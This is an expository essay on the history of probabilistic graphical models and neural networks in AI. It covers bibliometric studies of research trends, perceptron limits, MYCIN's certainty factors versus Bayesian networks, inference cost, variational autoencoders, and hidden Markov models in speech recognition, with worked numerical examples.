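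A first run produced 100 topics, of which the researchers kept the 36 that seemed relevant. They picked seed words for ten more to improve coverage, then ran the program again with all 46 as a starting point. A topic's strength in a given year is its average share across that year's papers:

strength = (sum of the topic's share in each paper) / (number of papers)

If a year had only two papers, with shares of 0.4 and 0.1, the strength would be their average, 0.25. Growth in the number of papers therefore doesn't raise the strength by itself.

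The topic whose leading words include "model", "word" and "probability" starts to climb around 1988. Hall and colleagues examined the ten papers from that year that scored highest on this topic and a related one, classification. Nine appeared at conferences, but only one of those was presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. Six were about speech or came from people who had already published on speech recognition. These six included IBM's proposal for statistical machine translation and a paper by Kenneth Church of AT&T on a program that labelled parts of speech. Hall and colleagues conclude that speech researchers played an important part in bringing statistical methods into the field.

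Ten papers is a small sample, and the program selected them by vocabulary, not influence. Still, they suggest that industrial speech laboratories were already spreading statistical methods to other fields in 1988, too soon after DARPA's first scored contest for the contest to have prompted the papers.

Three symbolic topics declined most steeply between 1978 and 2006: the logical analysis of sentence meaning, programs for understanding stories, and dialogue systems that reason about a speaker's plans. Topics related to meaning shrank overall until about 2001 and may then have recovered slightly.

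Speech recognition rises sharply in the data in 1989 and falls back after 1994 because the archive includes the proceedings of a DARPA workshop on speech and language that ran in those years. A reader who didn't know about the workshop could easily mistake the spike for a boom and a bust, and the same kind of mistake is possible in any study of this kind.

For *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles*, Wang and Zhang (2020) had an annotator read 4,641 papers from the ACL's annual meeting, from 1979 to 2015, and list every named algorithm. The list grew to 877 algorithms under 1,840 names. A program then searched the full text of all the papers for those names, and Wang and Zhang ranked the algorithms in each year by the share of papers that mentioned them.

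Grammars and parsing methods dominated the top ten until 1996, statistical machine learning from 1997 to 2013, and deep learning from 2014. Probabilistic vocabulary had started to rise in 1988, so the new methods took nearly a decade to outnumber the grammars. Hidden Markov models peaked in 2000 and conditional random fields in 2012. Seven of the hundred most influential algorithms over the whole period were probabilistic graphical models. That category ranked second of fourteen in average influence, and neural networks ranked fifth.

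### The surge of 2013

Koch and Peterson's study is the best-known account of the deep learning takeover. They searched the titles, abstracts and topic-model labels of about 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches. They then used a statistical method called LiteRate to estimate the underlying rate at which papers on each approach were appearing, with a margin of uncertainty, and to identify when that rate changed significantly.

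The rate for deep learning rises sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet, while the others stay level. Koch and Peterson write that the other approaches "effectively faded away", and explain in a footnote that constant output amounts to falling relevance in a field that grows exponentially. Later writers have dropped the footnote. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate AI, cites the study for the claim that Bayesian networks, Bayesian non-parametrics (models that can grow more complex as data accumulate), support vector machines and boosting (which combines many weak classifiers) have "rapidly faded away". Anyone who read only the review would conclude that people had stopped writing about these methods, but the original graph shows people writing about them as often as before.

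The two readings differ greatly because the field has grown so much. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the main-track papers at five top conferences and extracted keywords from them. The table compares their figures for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with those for an imaginary topic that produces 100 papers every year.

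| | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers at the five conferences | 2,445 | 19,800 |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (5.6%) | 1,202 (6.1%) |
| Imaginary topic with a flat count | 100 (4.1%) | 100 (0.5%) |

The conferences grew eightfold, so a hypothetical topic with a constant number of papers would have lost seven eighths of its share. Reinforcement learning's paper count grew almost ninefold, so its share rose only slightly. Khanbayov and Kurban present it as a case of steady growth, which is true of the count, but nearly all of the increase came from the conferences' expansion.

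Koch and Peterson's 14 conferences include the main meetings on machine learning, language and computer vision. They don't include the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a traditional venue for work on Bayesian networks, or the main speech and robotics conferences, where hidden Markov models and factor graphs were standard tools. Koch and Peterson's level curves are good evidence about general AI conferences, but weaker evidence about the communities that used probabilistic models most.

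### What a name can hide

Counting papers by their vocabulary can mislead when the vocabulary changes. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) sorted the papers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, into 31 clusters by vocabulary. From 1987 to 2015, the Bayesian inference cluster grew steadily while the neural network architecture cluster shrank steadily. The neural network cluster kept shrinking even after AlexNet appeared in 2012, probably because, as the paper suggests, neural network researchers had adopted the new vocabulary of deep learning from about 2011, and the old cluster didn't contain it.

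Authors also stop naming a method in titles and abstracts once everybody uses it. Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017, yet Khanbayov and Kurban find only modest and uneven growth for "transformer" as a separate topic during the years when language models came to dominate the conferences. Conditional random fields were probably undercounted in the same way. If a system for finding names has a neural network with a conditional random field as its last step, the title is likely to mention the neural network, and the conditional random field may appear only in the description of the method, where a search of titles and abstracts will miss it. Citation counts miss some uses too, because authors often name an algorithm without citing anyone for it, so Wang and Zhang counted mentions.

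Keyword counts can mislead when a term has two meanings. Wang and Zhang had to work out whether "BP" meant back-propagation or belief propagation, a method of inference in graphical models. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, dropped "GPT" from their searches in pharmacology, where it names a liver enzyme. Statisticians have long used "state space model" for probabilistic models of sequences with a hidden state, including close relatives of the hidden Markov model. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the keyword grew from 3 papers in 2023 to 42 in 2025, but this isn't evidence of a revival of probabilistic modelling, because these papers are mostly about neural architectures such as Mamba, which pass a hidden state along a sequence without treating it as random.

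Even when a term's meaning is fixed, a broader label can nearly triple the paper count. In the same 2025 data, Khanbayov and Kurban find 1,296 papers under the single label "large language models" and 3,720 with any keyword containing "language model".

### Have graphical models faded away?

Their share of AI research has fallen. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) analysed about 54,000 abstracts from 2007 to 2016 and found Markov random fields, which are graphical models without arrows, among the ten leading topics. From 2017 to 2025, no graphical model was among the five leading topics at the conferences Khanbayov and Kurban studied. Méndez Isla and colleagues searched for 255 techniques across all the sciences up to 2025, and the most frequent ones they plot, from 4.9 million publications, also include no graphical model.

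Probabilistic models aren't the only ones to have lost share. Méndez Isla and colleagues found that convolutional neural networks, the type behind AlexNet, levelled off and then lost share after 2021, as transformers and large language models spread. Logistic regression was the most common technique over the whole period they studied, at 11% of the publications, but it has been losing share since 2016.

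The evidence on absolute output is mixed. Koch and Peterson's curves are level, but they stop in 2018 and leave out hidden Markov models and conditional random fields, covering only Bayesian networks. For later years, the best available substitute is the broader category of Bayesian methods, which only partly overlaps with graphical models. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,000 papers from CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS, describes the Bayesian share as flat or slightly down up to 2025. By Khanbayov and Kurban's figures, those three conferences published 7,143 papers in 2023 and 11,851 in 2025. A flat share would therefore mean about two thirds more Bayesian papers in two years. The number would have fallen only if the share had dropped by more than about two fifths, far more than the slight decline the survey describes.

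*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), however, found a decline in classical inference. By the ratio of papers published in 2022–2024 to those published in 2019–2021, it was among the five topics that fell most, all of them in machine learning. This is the most direct evidence of shrinking output, but the other four topics include the training of deep networks, graph learning and offline reinforcement learning (which learns from recorded data). Khanbayov and Kurban, by contrast, found that graph neural networks grew steadily and that offline reinforcement learning peaked after 2022 at 1.6 times its 2022 level. Because the two studies of such recent papers disagree about which topics are growing, the fall in classical inference is weak evidence that graphical models are disappearing.

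Publication counts are a poor guide to how widely a method is used, since people seldom write papers about software that already works. But they can occasionally show one method replacing another. Hall and colleagues used LDA to chart the rise of probability. Méndez Isla and colleagues cite research showing that BERTopic, a tool built on a neural language model, has since displaced LDA as the standard way to analyse large collections of text.

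Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, are harder to classify. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, and a neural network supplies the probabilities for each step. Those probabilities multiply together to form a probabilistic graphical model, and the 2020 paper that set off the boom called them "denoising diffusion probabilistic models". Khanbayov and Kurban count about 128 papers on them in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025. Most researchers who build them would call the work deep learning, and a search for "graphical model" would miss nearly all of these papers.

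## Mathematical arguments: the limits of perceptrons and the case for probability

Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons cannot compute certain simple functions. Critics of probability calculated that a full probability table needs far too many numbers. Both arguments were correct for the models they examined, but they lost much of their force when researchers developed slightly richer models, adding hidden layers to perceptrons and conditional independence to probabilistic models.

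### What one threshold unit cannot do

A staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up. This is the exclusive-or function from Hawkins's 1961 review. Write x1 and x2 for the two switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. A threshold unit with weights w1 and w2 outputs 1 if its weighted sum is greater than a threshold t. To work the light, it would have to meet four conditions:

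- Both switches down, light off: 0 ≤ t
- Only x1 up, light on: w1 > t
- Only x2 up, light on: w2 > t
- Both switches up, light off: w1 + w2 ≤ t

Adding w1 > t and w2 > t gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t, which contradicts the last condition. No correct set of weights exists, so training cannot find one, even with Rosenblatt's learning rule, which always reaches a correct set if there is one.

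The unit could compute exclusive-or with an extra input that is 1 when both switches are up and 0 otherwise. Then x1 + x2 − 2 × (both up) is 1 when the light should be on and 0 when it should be off. Minsky and Papert asked how many basic inputs such an extra input must combine. They considered figures made of black squares on a white grid. Each extra input is 1 if every square in a particular set is black, and the perceptron compares a weighted sum of these inputs with a threshold. They defined the order of a question as the number of squares in the largest set it requires. Exclusive-or has order 2 because it requires an input that combines both switches.

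Their best-known case is parity, or whether the number of black squares is odd. On a grid of n squares its order is n, so at least one clue must cover the whole grid. Suppose clues of at most k squares were enough. Rearranging the squares doesn't change the answer, so we can average the weights over all rearrangements and get another working perceptron in which clues of equal size have equal weights. If m squares are black, the number of satisfied clues of size j is the number of ways to choose j squares from m, which is a polynomial in m of degree j. The weighted sum is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it switches sides n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree at most k can switch sides at most k times, so k must be at least n.

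Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed clue size is enough, on grids of every size, to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Some questions are easy, such as whether a figure is convex. Clues of three squares are enough for that, because any dent or gap puts a white square between two black ones. The theorems hold for grids of every size, so a perceptron's success on small pictures did not guarantee that a bigger perceptron would succeed on large ones.

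### Hidden layers and backpropagation

A hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output, removes the obstacle. For the staircase light, one hidden unit fires when at least one switch is up (x1 + x2 > 0.5), and another fires when both are up (x1 + x2 > 1.5). The output unit subtracts the second signal from the first and fires if the result is more than 0.5.

The same trick works for parity. For n squares, the network has n hidden units, the first of which fires if at least one square is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. Their output weights alternate +1, −1, +1, −1. With five black squares the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. For 20 squares this takes 20 hidden units, while a perceptron built from all-black clues needs all 1,048,575 possible clues.

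None of this contradicts Minsky and Papert, whose theorems covered machines with fixed clues. In a deeper network, training adjusts the clues as well. This was difficult in practice because labelled examples give the right answer for the output unit but not for the hidden ones. Hard thresholds add to the difficulty, since a small change to a weight usually has no effect and occasionally flips the answer.

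Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth function, such as the 1/(1 + e^(−s)) of the one-unit network, and uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose the output unit gives 0.8 where the right answer is 0, so the error is 0.8. A hidden unit sent it the value 0.6 along a weight of 1.5. The hidden unit's share of the error is 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6), or about 0.29. The product of the last two factors measures how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its input. With a step size of 0.1, a weight that brought the hidden unit an input of 1 drops by about 0.029. The calculation can continue backwards through any number of layers.

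Rosenblatt's rule was guaranteed to succeed on any problem that his machine could represent, but backpropagation has no such guarantee. It adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, and depending on where they start, it can stop at a poor solution, occasionally even on exclusive-or. In 1989 George Cybenko and others proved that one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. This result removed an objection to neural networks, but it doesn't give the number of units needed or a way to find the weights, so experiments had to show that training worked.

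### Why AI researchers avoided probability

Symbolic AI had its own difficulty, since many of the rules people offer are only usually true. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes considered probability as a remedy in a 1969 paper about expressing common sense in logic. They agreed that programs would eventually have to make statements about probabilities, but objected to attaching a number to every sentence. They saw no clear way to choose numbers for statements about all or some things, and thought people don't ordinarily have the information needed to assign numerical probabilities. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, dates AI's sustained attack on probability from their verdict that it was "epistemologically inadequate", which roughly means unable to express what people actually know.

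A full probability table for 30 yes/no propositions needs more than a billion numbers, which seemed to support those who thought probability was impractical for AI. Some medical programs avoided such tables by assuming that symptoms are independent of one another among patients with the same disease. Critics called this method "idiot Bayes" because the assumption was often false.

MYCIN, a Stanford expert system of the 1970s that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, took a different route. The specialists who supplied its rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in a 1984 book, MYCIN's developers recall that they first meant to use probabilities. They ended up with a number of their own, the certainty factor, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a conclusion.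 When two rules with positive factors a and b support the same conclusion, the combined factor is

a + b(1 − a)

Suppose a radio report that an accident has killed thousands has a certainty factor of 0.6, and a television report of the same has a factor of 0.5. Together they give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the television report closes half of the remaining gap between 0.6 and certainty. If both stations were repeating one telephone interview, the second report would add little or nothing, but the formula would still give 0.8 because it doesn't account for where the reports came from. Henrion made this point with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, imagining a listener who hears the same death toll from radio, television and newspapers and then learns that they all relied on one unconfirmed call from Moscow.

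Repetition also pushes the total towards 1. MYCIN's developers found that eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 together give a total of about 0.999. In early versions, one contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 cut this to 0.199, just below the 0.2 that MYCIN required to treat a conclusion as known. In about 1977 the developers changed the formula for conflicting evidence to divide the difference between the supporting and contrary factors by 1 minus the smaller factor, which leaves 0.995.

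The developers defended certainty factors mainly by pointing to MYCIN's good medical decisions. In 1979 two of them, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact numbers mattered by rounding them and rerunning ten meningitis cases. Rounding every factor to the nearest fifth changed the list of likely organisms in three cases and the treatment in none. Allowing only 0, 0.5 and 1 changed the list in nine cases and the treatment in three. Treatment depended little on the exact numbers partly because MYCIN's chains of rules were short, a single rule often settled a conclusion, and one drug can cover several organisms. This is a good defence of MYCIN but weak support for certainty factors, because if treatments barely depend on the numbers, good treatments are little evidence that the method of combining the numbers is right.

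The factors also mixed the probability of a disease with the harm of missing it, which decision theory keeps separate. For example, MYCIN gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in burned patients partly because infections with it are often fatal and resist common antibiotics.

### The reply from the probability camp

*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that AI's many schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". The statistician Dennis Lindley made this a challenge in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), claiming that probability can do anything the alternatives can do, and do it better.

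One argument for this view involves betting. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns £1 whatever the weather, a loss of 20 pence. Henrion cites the general result that people who bet on beliefs that break the laws of probability can be led into a guaranteed loss.

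Another argument goes back to the physicist Richard Cox. Heckerman, one of the leading advocates of probability in AI, sets it out in his memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023). He assumes that a single number expresses how strongly a person believes something, that the belief in "x and y" depends only on the belief in x given y and the belief in y, and that the belief in "not x" depends only on the belief in x. There are two ways to break "x and y and z" into pairs, and both must give the same answer, so the function that combines the beliefs must be associative, as addition and multiplication are. With some technical conditions, it follows that the numbers must obey the laws of probability, apart from a possible change of scale.

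Supporters of the alternatives can reject the assumption that a single number can represent a degree of belief. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient and a doctor with a lot of evenly balanced evidence might both put the chance of a disease at 0.5, although one knows much more than the other. Dempster–Shafer theory uses two figures, one for the evidence that supports a claim and one for the evidence that is compatible with it. Henrion reports the usual reply, which is that a range of probabilities, or a probability distribution over the probability itself, can express the same difference.

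Heckerman's own contribution was more damaging to certainty factors because it exposed a flaw in their original definition. He was a student of Edward Shortliffe, who had created them with Bruce Buchanan. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), which he had presented in 1985, showed that the definition made the answer depend on the order of the evidence. If a conclusion has a probability of 0.4, and one clue has a factor of 0.7 and another has a factor of −0.5, using the favourable clue first gives a final probability of 0.41, and using it second gives 0.76.

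He then found a definition that works. It uses the likelihood ratio of a clue, which is the probability of seeing the clue if the conclusion is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the conclusion is false. For clues in favour, the certainty factor is 1 − 1/ratio, so a factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Under Bayes' theorem, the ratios of independent clues multiply. The combined ratio is 5, which corresponds to a factor of 0.8, the same result as MYCIN's formula gives. The formula is therefore Bayes' theorem with an assumption that the clues are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article from the early 1990s, notes that this is stronger than the "idiot Bayes" assumption and almost impossible to satisfy when there are more than two possible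 diagnoses. Researchers who had rejected probability because its independence assumptions were false had unknowingly adopted a stricter one.

### A common cause in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can include the shared source. Let D mean that thousands have died, S that a news agency carries the claim, R that the radio repeats it and T that television repeats it. Arrows run from D to S and from S to both R and T, so S is the common cause of the two reports:

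P(D, S, R, T) = P(D) × P(S | D) × P(R | S) × P(T | S)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D has a prior probability of 0.2. The agency reports the claim with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The radio station reports it with probability 0.8 if the agency does and never otherwise. The television station reports it with probability 0.88 if the agency does and 0.08 otherwise.

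The radio report alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.16 = 2.5, and the television report alone has a ratio of 0.48/0.24 = 2. These match the certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5. But the radio report proves that the agency carried the claim, and whether television reports the claim depends only on the agency, so the television report adds no further evidence about D. The ratio for both reports is still 2.5, and the probability of D rises from 0.2 to 0.38. Treating the reports as independent gives a ratio of 5 and a probability of 0.56.

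Someone has to know about the shared source, or at least suspect it, and add the variable S to the network. Without S, arrows drawn directly from D to each report would produce the same double counting as MYCIN's formula.

Networks can also handle two causes of one effect, and Heckerman regarded the difficulty uncertain rules have with this as a basic weakness. In his encyclopedia example, two neighbours call Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, and he then hears on the radio about an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. With certainty factors, the rules run from newscast to earthquake, from earthquake to alarm and from alarm to burglary. Multiplying the factors along this chain gives 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, so news of an earthquake becomes strong evidence of a burglary.

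Heckerman also gives a fully specified Bayesian network for the story, and calculating with it gives sensible answers. The two calls raise the chance of a burglary from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 630. The newscast then raises the probability that the alarm is ringing from 0.17 to 0.73, but lowers the chance of a burglary to about 1 in 1,700, because an earthquake would explain the noise. No fixed factor on a rule from "alarm" to "burglary" can reproduce this, since the effect of the alarm depends on why Holmes believes it is ringing.

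This network needs 12 numbers instead of the 63 in a full table. A network of thirty yes/no variables with no more than three parents each needs at most 240 numbers, eight per variable. A full table for those thirty variables would need about a billion, which had seemed to rule out using probability.

People can also supply these numbers. Heckerman cites research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people are usually most comfortable judging how likely an effect is given its cause. Doctors prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom. That frequency is fairly stable, whereas how often the symptom indicates the disease depends on how common that disease and other diseases that cause the symptom are at the time. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, so its experts had to judge how strongly a symptom indicated a disease, which is harder.

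Judea Pearl turned these observations into a general theory of how prediction and diagnosis interact. He also argued that people can easily judge whether one thing directly affects another, even if they can't put a number on it. Drawing the arrows first therefore breaks one impossible judgement into many small ones. Charniak (1991) described the ideas behind Bayesian networks as "a product of many hands". The geneticist Sewall Wright had drawn similar graphs in 1921. In his memoir, Heckerman also connects Bayesian networks to the rule-based programs. By his account, a network of uncertain rules for finding minerals, a variant of the certainty factor model, inspired the decision analysts Ron Howard and James Matheson to develop influence diagrams. He writes that Pearl began his work on networks after hearing Howard speak.

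The remaining doubt was whether anyone could build a large system this way. Heckerman and colleagues built Pathfinder, a program that diagnosed lymph node diseases from features a pathologist sees under a microscope. The first version assumed that the features were independent given the disease. The builders knew this was wrong, but the program worked well. For a larger version with more than 60 diseases and 100 features, their expert, Bharat Nathwani, would have had to judge almost 10,000 probabilities even with that assumption. Heckerman let him group the diseases that a feature doesn't help to distinguish and give one set of numbers for each group. Heckerman reports that the resulting diagnoses were accurate, but he had an interest in the result because he helped to found a company that sold such systems. The 1992 article *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* is better evidence of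 how the argument went, because in it Shortliffe, who invented certainty factors, joined Heckerman, his former critic, in recommending Bayesian networks.

### The cost of exact answers

Even a compact model can be slow to give an answer. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", A, B and C become fair coin tosses. Each bracket gets a variable that is true when the bracket holds, and a final variable is true when both brackets hold. The probability that the final variable is true is the share of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C that satisfy the formula, which here is 4/8.

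For a longer formula, the probability is above zero exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, and a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, so nobody knows a fast method for exact inference in every network. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general.

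These results concern the worst case, and inference in many useful networks is far easier. For a chain of 100 yes/no variables, the full table has about 10^30 entries, but a program can add up the cases for one variable at a time, keeping only a two-entry table, and finish in about 400 multiplications. Hidden Markov models are chains of this kind. Exact inference is also fast on trees whose variables have few parents, and in Pathfinder, where the disease is a single variable with about 60 values.

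Exact inference takes a lot of computation when loops create large clusters of variables. Jin Kim and Pearl's original algorithm for Bayesian networks worked only when there was at most one route between any two variables. For a picture of 30 by 30 yes/no pixels, each linked to its neighbours, the standard exact method needs tables with about a billion entries.

Henrion suggested simulation to get around this problem. The program generates many random worlds from the network, keeps those that match the evidence and counts how often the conclusion holds among them. The time to generate each world grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but when the evidence is rare, the program discards most of the worlds it generates. With Heckerman's numbers, about one simulated world in 41,000 would contain both phone calls and the newscast, and very few of those would contain a burglary.

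### Neural networks that fill in the model

A simple feed-forward neural network does roughly one multiplication per weight, whatever the input, so it is an attractive way to approximate a hard inference. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, trains one neural network to define a probabilistic model and another to do the inference.

The graphical model has only two nodes, with an arrow from z, a hidden list of numbers, to x, the observed data, which might be an image. The model draws z from a standard bell curve, and a neural network called the decoder turns z into a probability distribution over images. The joint distribution is P(z) × P(x | z), as in any two-variable Bayesian network, but the decoder replaces the table of conditional probabilities.

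Training the model requires P(x), the total probability of an image over all possible values of z. Finding the hidden numbers behind a given image requires P(z | x). With a neural decoder, neither has a usable formula. The other network, the encoder, therefore takes x and produces an approximate distribution q(z). Training adjusts both networks to raise the right-hand side of

log P(x) ≥ average over q of [log P(x, z) − log q(z)]

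For example, suppose z has only two values, each with a probability of 0.5, and the image has a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other. Then P(x) is 0.5, and the correct q gives the two values probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With that q, the right-hand side equals log 0.5 exactly. If the encoder instead gives each value 0.5, the right-hand side falls to log 0.4. Raising the right-hand side therefore improves the encoder's guesses as well as the model's fit to the data. To let backpropagation reach the encoder, the program computes each z as a mean plus a spread times a random number, and the encoder supplies only the mean and the spread.

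The encoder is fast, but in a realistic model it is hard to tell how far its guess is from the true answer, because checking it involves the same sum that the encoder was meant to avoid. The numbers in z also have no agreed meaning, unlike variables such as "earthquake" or "alarm" in a network that a person has drawn.

Structured variants recover some of that meaning by replacing the bell curve with a richer graphical model. Matthew Johnson and colleagues did this in 2016 with models such as clusters and sequences of hidden states. Their encoder produces scores in a form that the graphical model's algorithms can combine exactly. The neural networks handle the messy relation between hidden variables and raw data, leaving the graphical model to represent how the hidden variables relate to one another.

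*Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses many related datasets to learn a part of the model that people usually choose by hand. Its simplest example starts with points in round clusters and twists each dataset into a spiral in the same way. Ordinary clustering fails on the twisted points, and one dataset doesn't contain enough information to work out the twist. By comparing several datasets, the method recovers the twist, apart from an overall rotation, and then finds the right clusters. This example assumes the general form of the twist is known. When it isn't, Zhang and Wang represent the twist with a neural network.

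For images, the method treats each picture as a dataset and each object in it as a cluster of pixels. A neural network converts every pixel into a point. The program then alternates between assigning each point to clusters with probabilities that favour the nearest centres, and moving each centre to a weighted average of its points and some reference centres shared by all the pictures. After several rounds, a decoder reconstructs the picture approximately from the centres, and backpropagation through all these steps adjusts the neural networks. The method works similarly for text, with documents as datasets and topics as clusters of words.

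The clustering steps closely resemble Slot Attention, a neural network component from 2020 that separates images into objects. Its designers did not derive it from a graphical model, but Zhang and Wang conclude that it works mainly because it is an approximate clustering model, and only secondarily because of its attention mechanism. The two methods still differ, since Slot Attention compares pixels and objects with a scaled dot product instead of a distance, and updates its objects with a learned function instead of a plain average. The equations allow a probabilistic interpretation, but only experiments that vary these parts separately could show that this interpretation explains the performance.

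## Speech recognition experiments: neural networks inside hidden Markov models

For nearly four decades, speech recognition engineers have changed the probabilistic or the neural part of a system and measured the difference. Their usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. A recording contains hundreds of short slices of sound and its transcript contains a few words, and normally nobody has marked which slices belong to which word. The hidden Markov model (HMM) treats this matching as a hidden variable and sums over every possible match. Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* dates the arrival of such models in speech processing to the mid-1970s.

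### A two-state example

At each step, an HMM either stays in its current state or moves to another, and the resulting state produces an observation. The transition table gives the probability of each next state, and the emission table gives the probability of each observation in a given state. The program must infer the states from the observations alone.

Take a recogniser that examines a recording every 10 milliseconds and classes each slice, or frame, as quiet or hissing. It has two states, silence and the sound "s", and these invented probabilities:

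| State | Next state is silence | Next state is "s" | Frame is quiet | Frame is hissing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "s" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The recording has three frames, the first quiet and the next two hissing. It always starts in silence, so four paths through the states are possible. The path silence, "s", "s" has a probability of 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.8) × (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.08064. The other three have probabilities of 0.01152 (silence, silence, "s"), 0.00576 (silence throughout) and 0.00432 (silence, "s", silence). The four add up to 0.10224, the probability of these three frames under the model.

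One second of sound has 100 frames and 2^99 paths, too many for a program to list. The forward recursion reaches the same total by adding up the cases one step at a time, as exact inference can on any chain, while keeping only one number per state. To update a state, the program multiplies each old number by the probability of moving from its state to the new one, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the probability of the new frame.

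| Frame | Silence | "s" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, quiet | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2, hissing | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 |
| 3, hissing | (0.072 × 0.8 + 0.144 × 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.01008 | (0.072 × 0.2 + 0.144 × 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.09216 |

The last row adds up to 0.10224, as before, and each further frame costs the same small amount of work.

Viterbi search finds the single most probable path. It runs the same recursion but keeps the largest product instead of adding the products. At frame 3, the value for "s" is 0.8 times the larger of 0.072 × 0.2 and 0.144 × 0.7, which is 0.08064. The program records that this value came from "s" at frame 2, which came from silence at frame 1. Tracing back gives the path silence, "s", "s", which accounts for 79% of the total probability.

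A program can also learn the tables from recordings in which nobody has marked the states. In the example, the paths with silence at frame 2 account for 0.01728 of the 0.10224, or 17%. The program therefore counts frame 2 as 0.17 of a hissing frame for silence and 0.83 of one for "s". It adds up such fractions over all its recordings, recalculates the tables and repeats. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, the final report on the system BBN built for DARPA, stress how much labour this saved, since their recordings needed only a list of the words spoken.

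A working recogniser chains many small HMMs together. Dinuwan (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Low-Resource Sinhala*, a review of work on Sri Lanka's main language, describes the classic design, in which each phoneme (a distinct sound of the language) has three states in a row. A dictionary joins phonemes into words, and a language model gives the probability of each sequence of words. By Bayes' theorem, the best transcript is the word sequence W with the highest value of

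P(recording | W) × P(W)

The HMM supplies the first factor and the language model the second. Engineers can therefore improve the language model with ordinary text, which is far more plentiful than transcribed speech.

### Checking the 1987 and 1988 contests

John Makhoul, whom Koch and Peterson interviewed about DARPA's first contests, had helped build BBN's winning HMM. The evaluation records broadly support Koch and Peterson's account of a narrow win over Carnegie Mellon's rule-based program in 1987 and a clear one in 1988, but they show that the two systems were not tested under the same conditions in 1987.

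David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, wrote the test procedures. Both systems transcribed sentences from a naval planning task with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In March 1987 BBN tested its system on 100 sentences from four people whose voices it had been able to train on. About a month later Carnegie Mellon tested its program, ANGEL, on a different 100 sentences from ten people, without training on their voices, which is harder. According to Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, the sites also had wide freedom to choose a grammar (the limits on which words could follow which), and each could use its own scoring software. Both sites had the full list of sentences from which the test sentences were drawn, and in some cases the builders had fitted their grammars to it.

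The choice of grammar alone could have decided a close result. Schwartz and colleagues found that BBN's error rate rose roughly with the square root of the number of words the program had to choose among at each point, so a grammar that leaves ten choices would produce about 40% as many errors as one that leaves sixty. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the March workshop, treats the exercise as a rehearsal for a demonstration in October.

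The closest thing to a common test in March was a live one, in which three people visited both laboratories and read 30 sentences each. But BBN's system first adapted to each visitor with ten extra sentences, and the machines were so slow that a visitor got through only three to five sentences interactively in half an hour.

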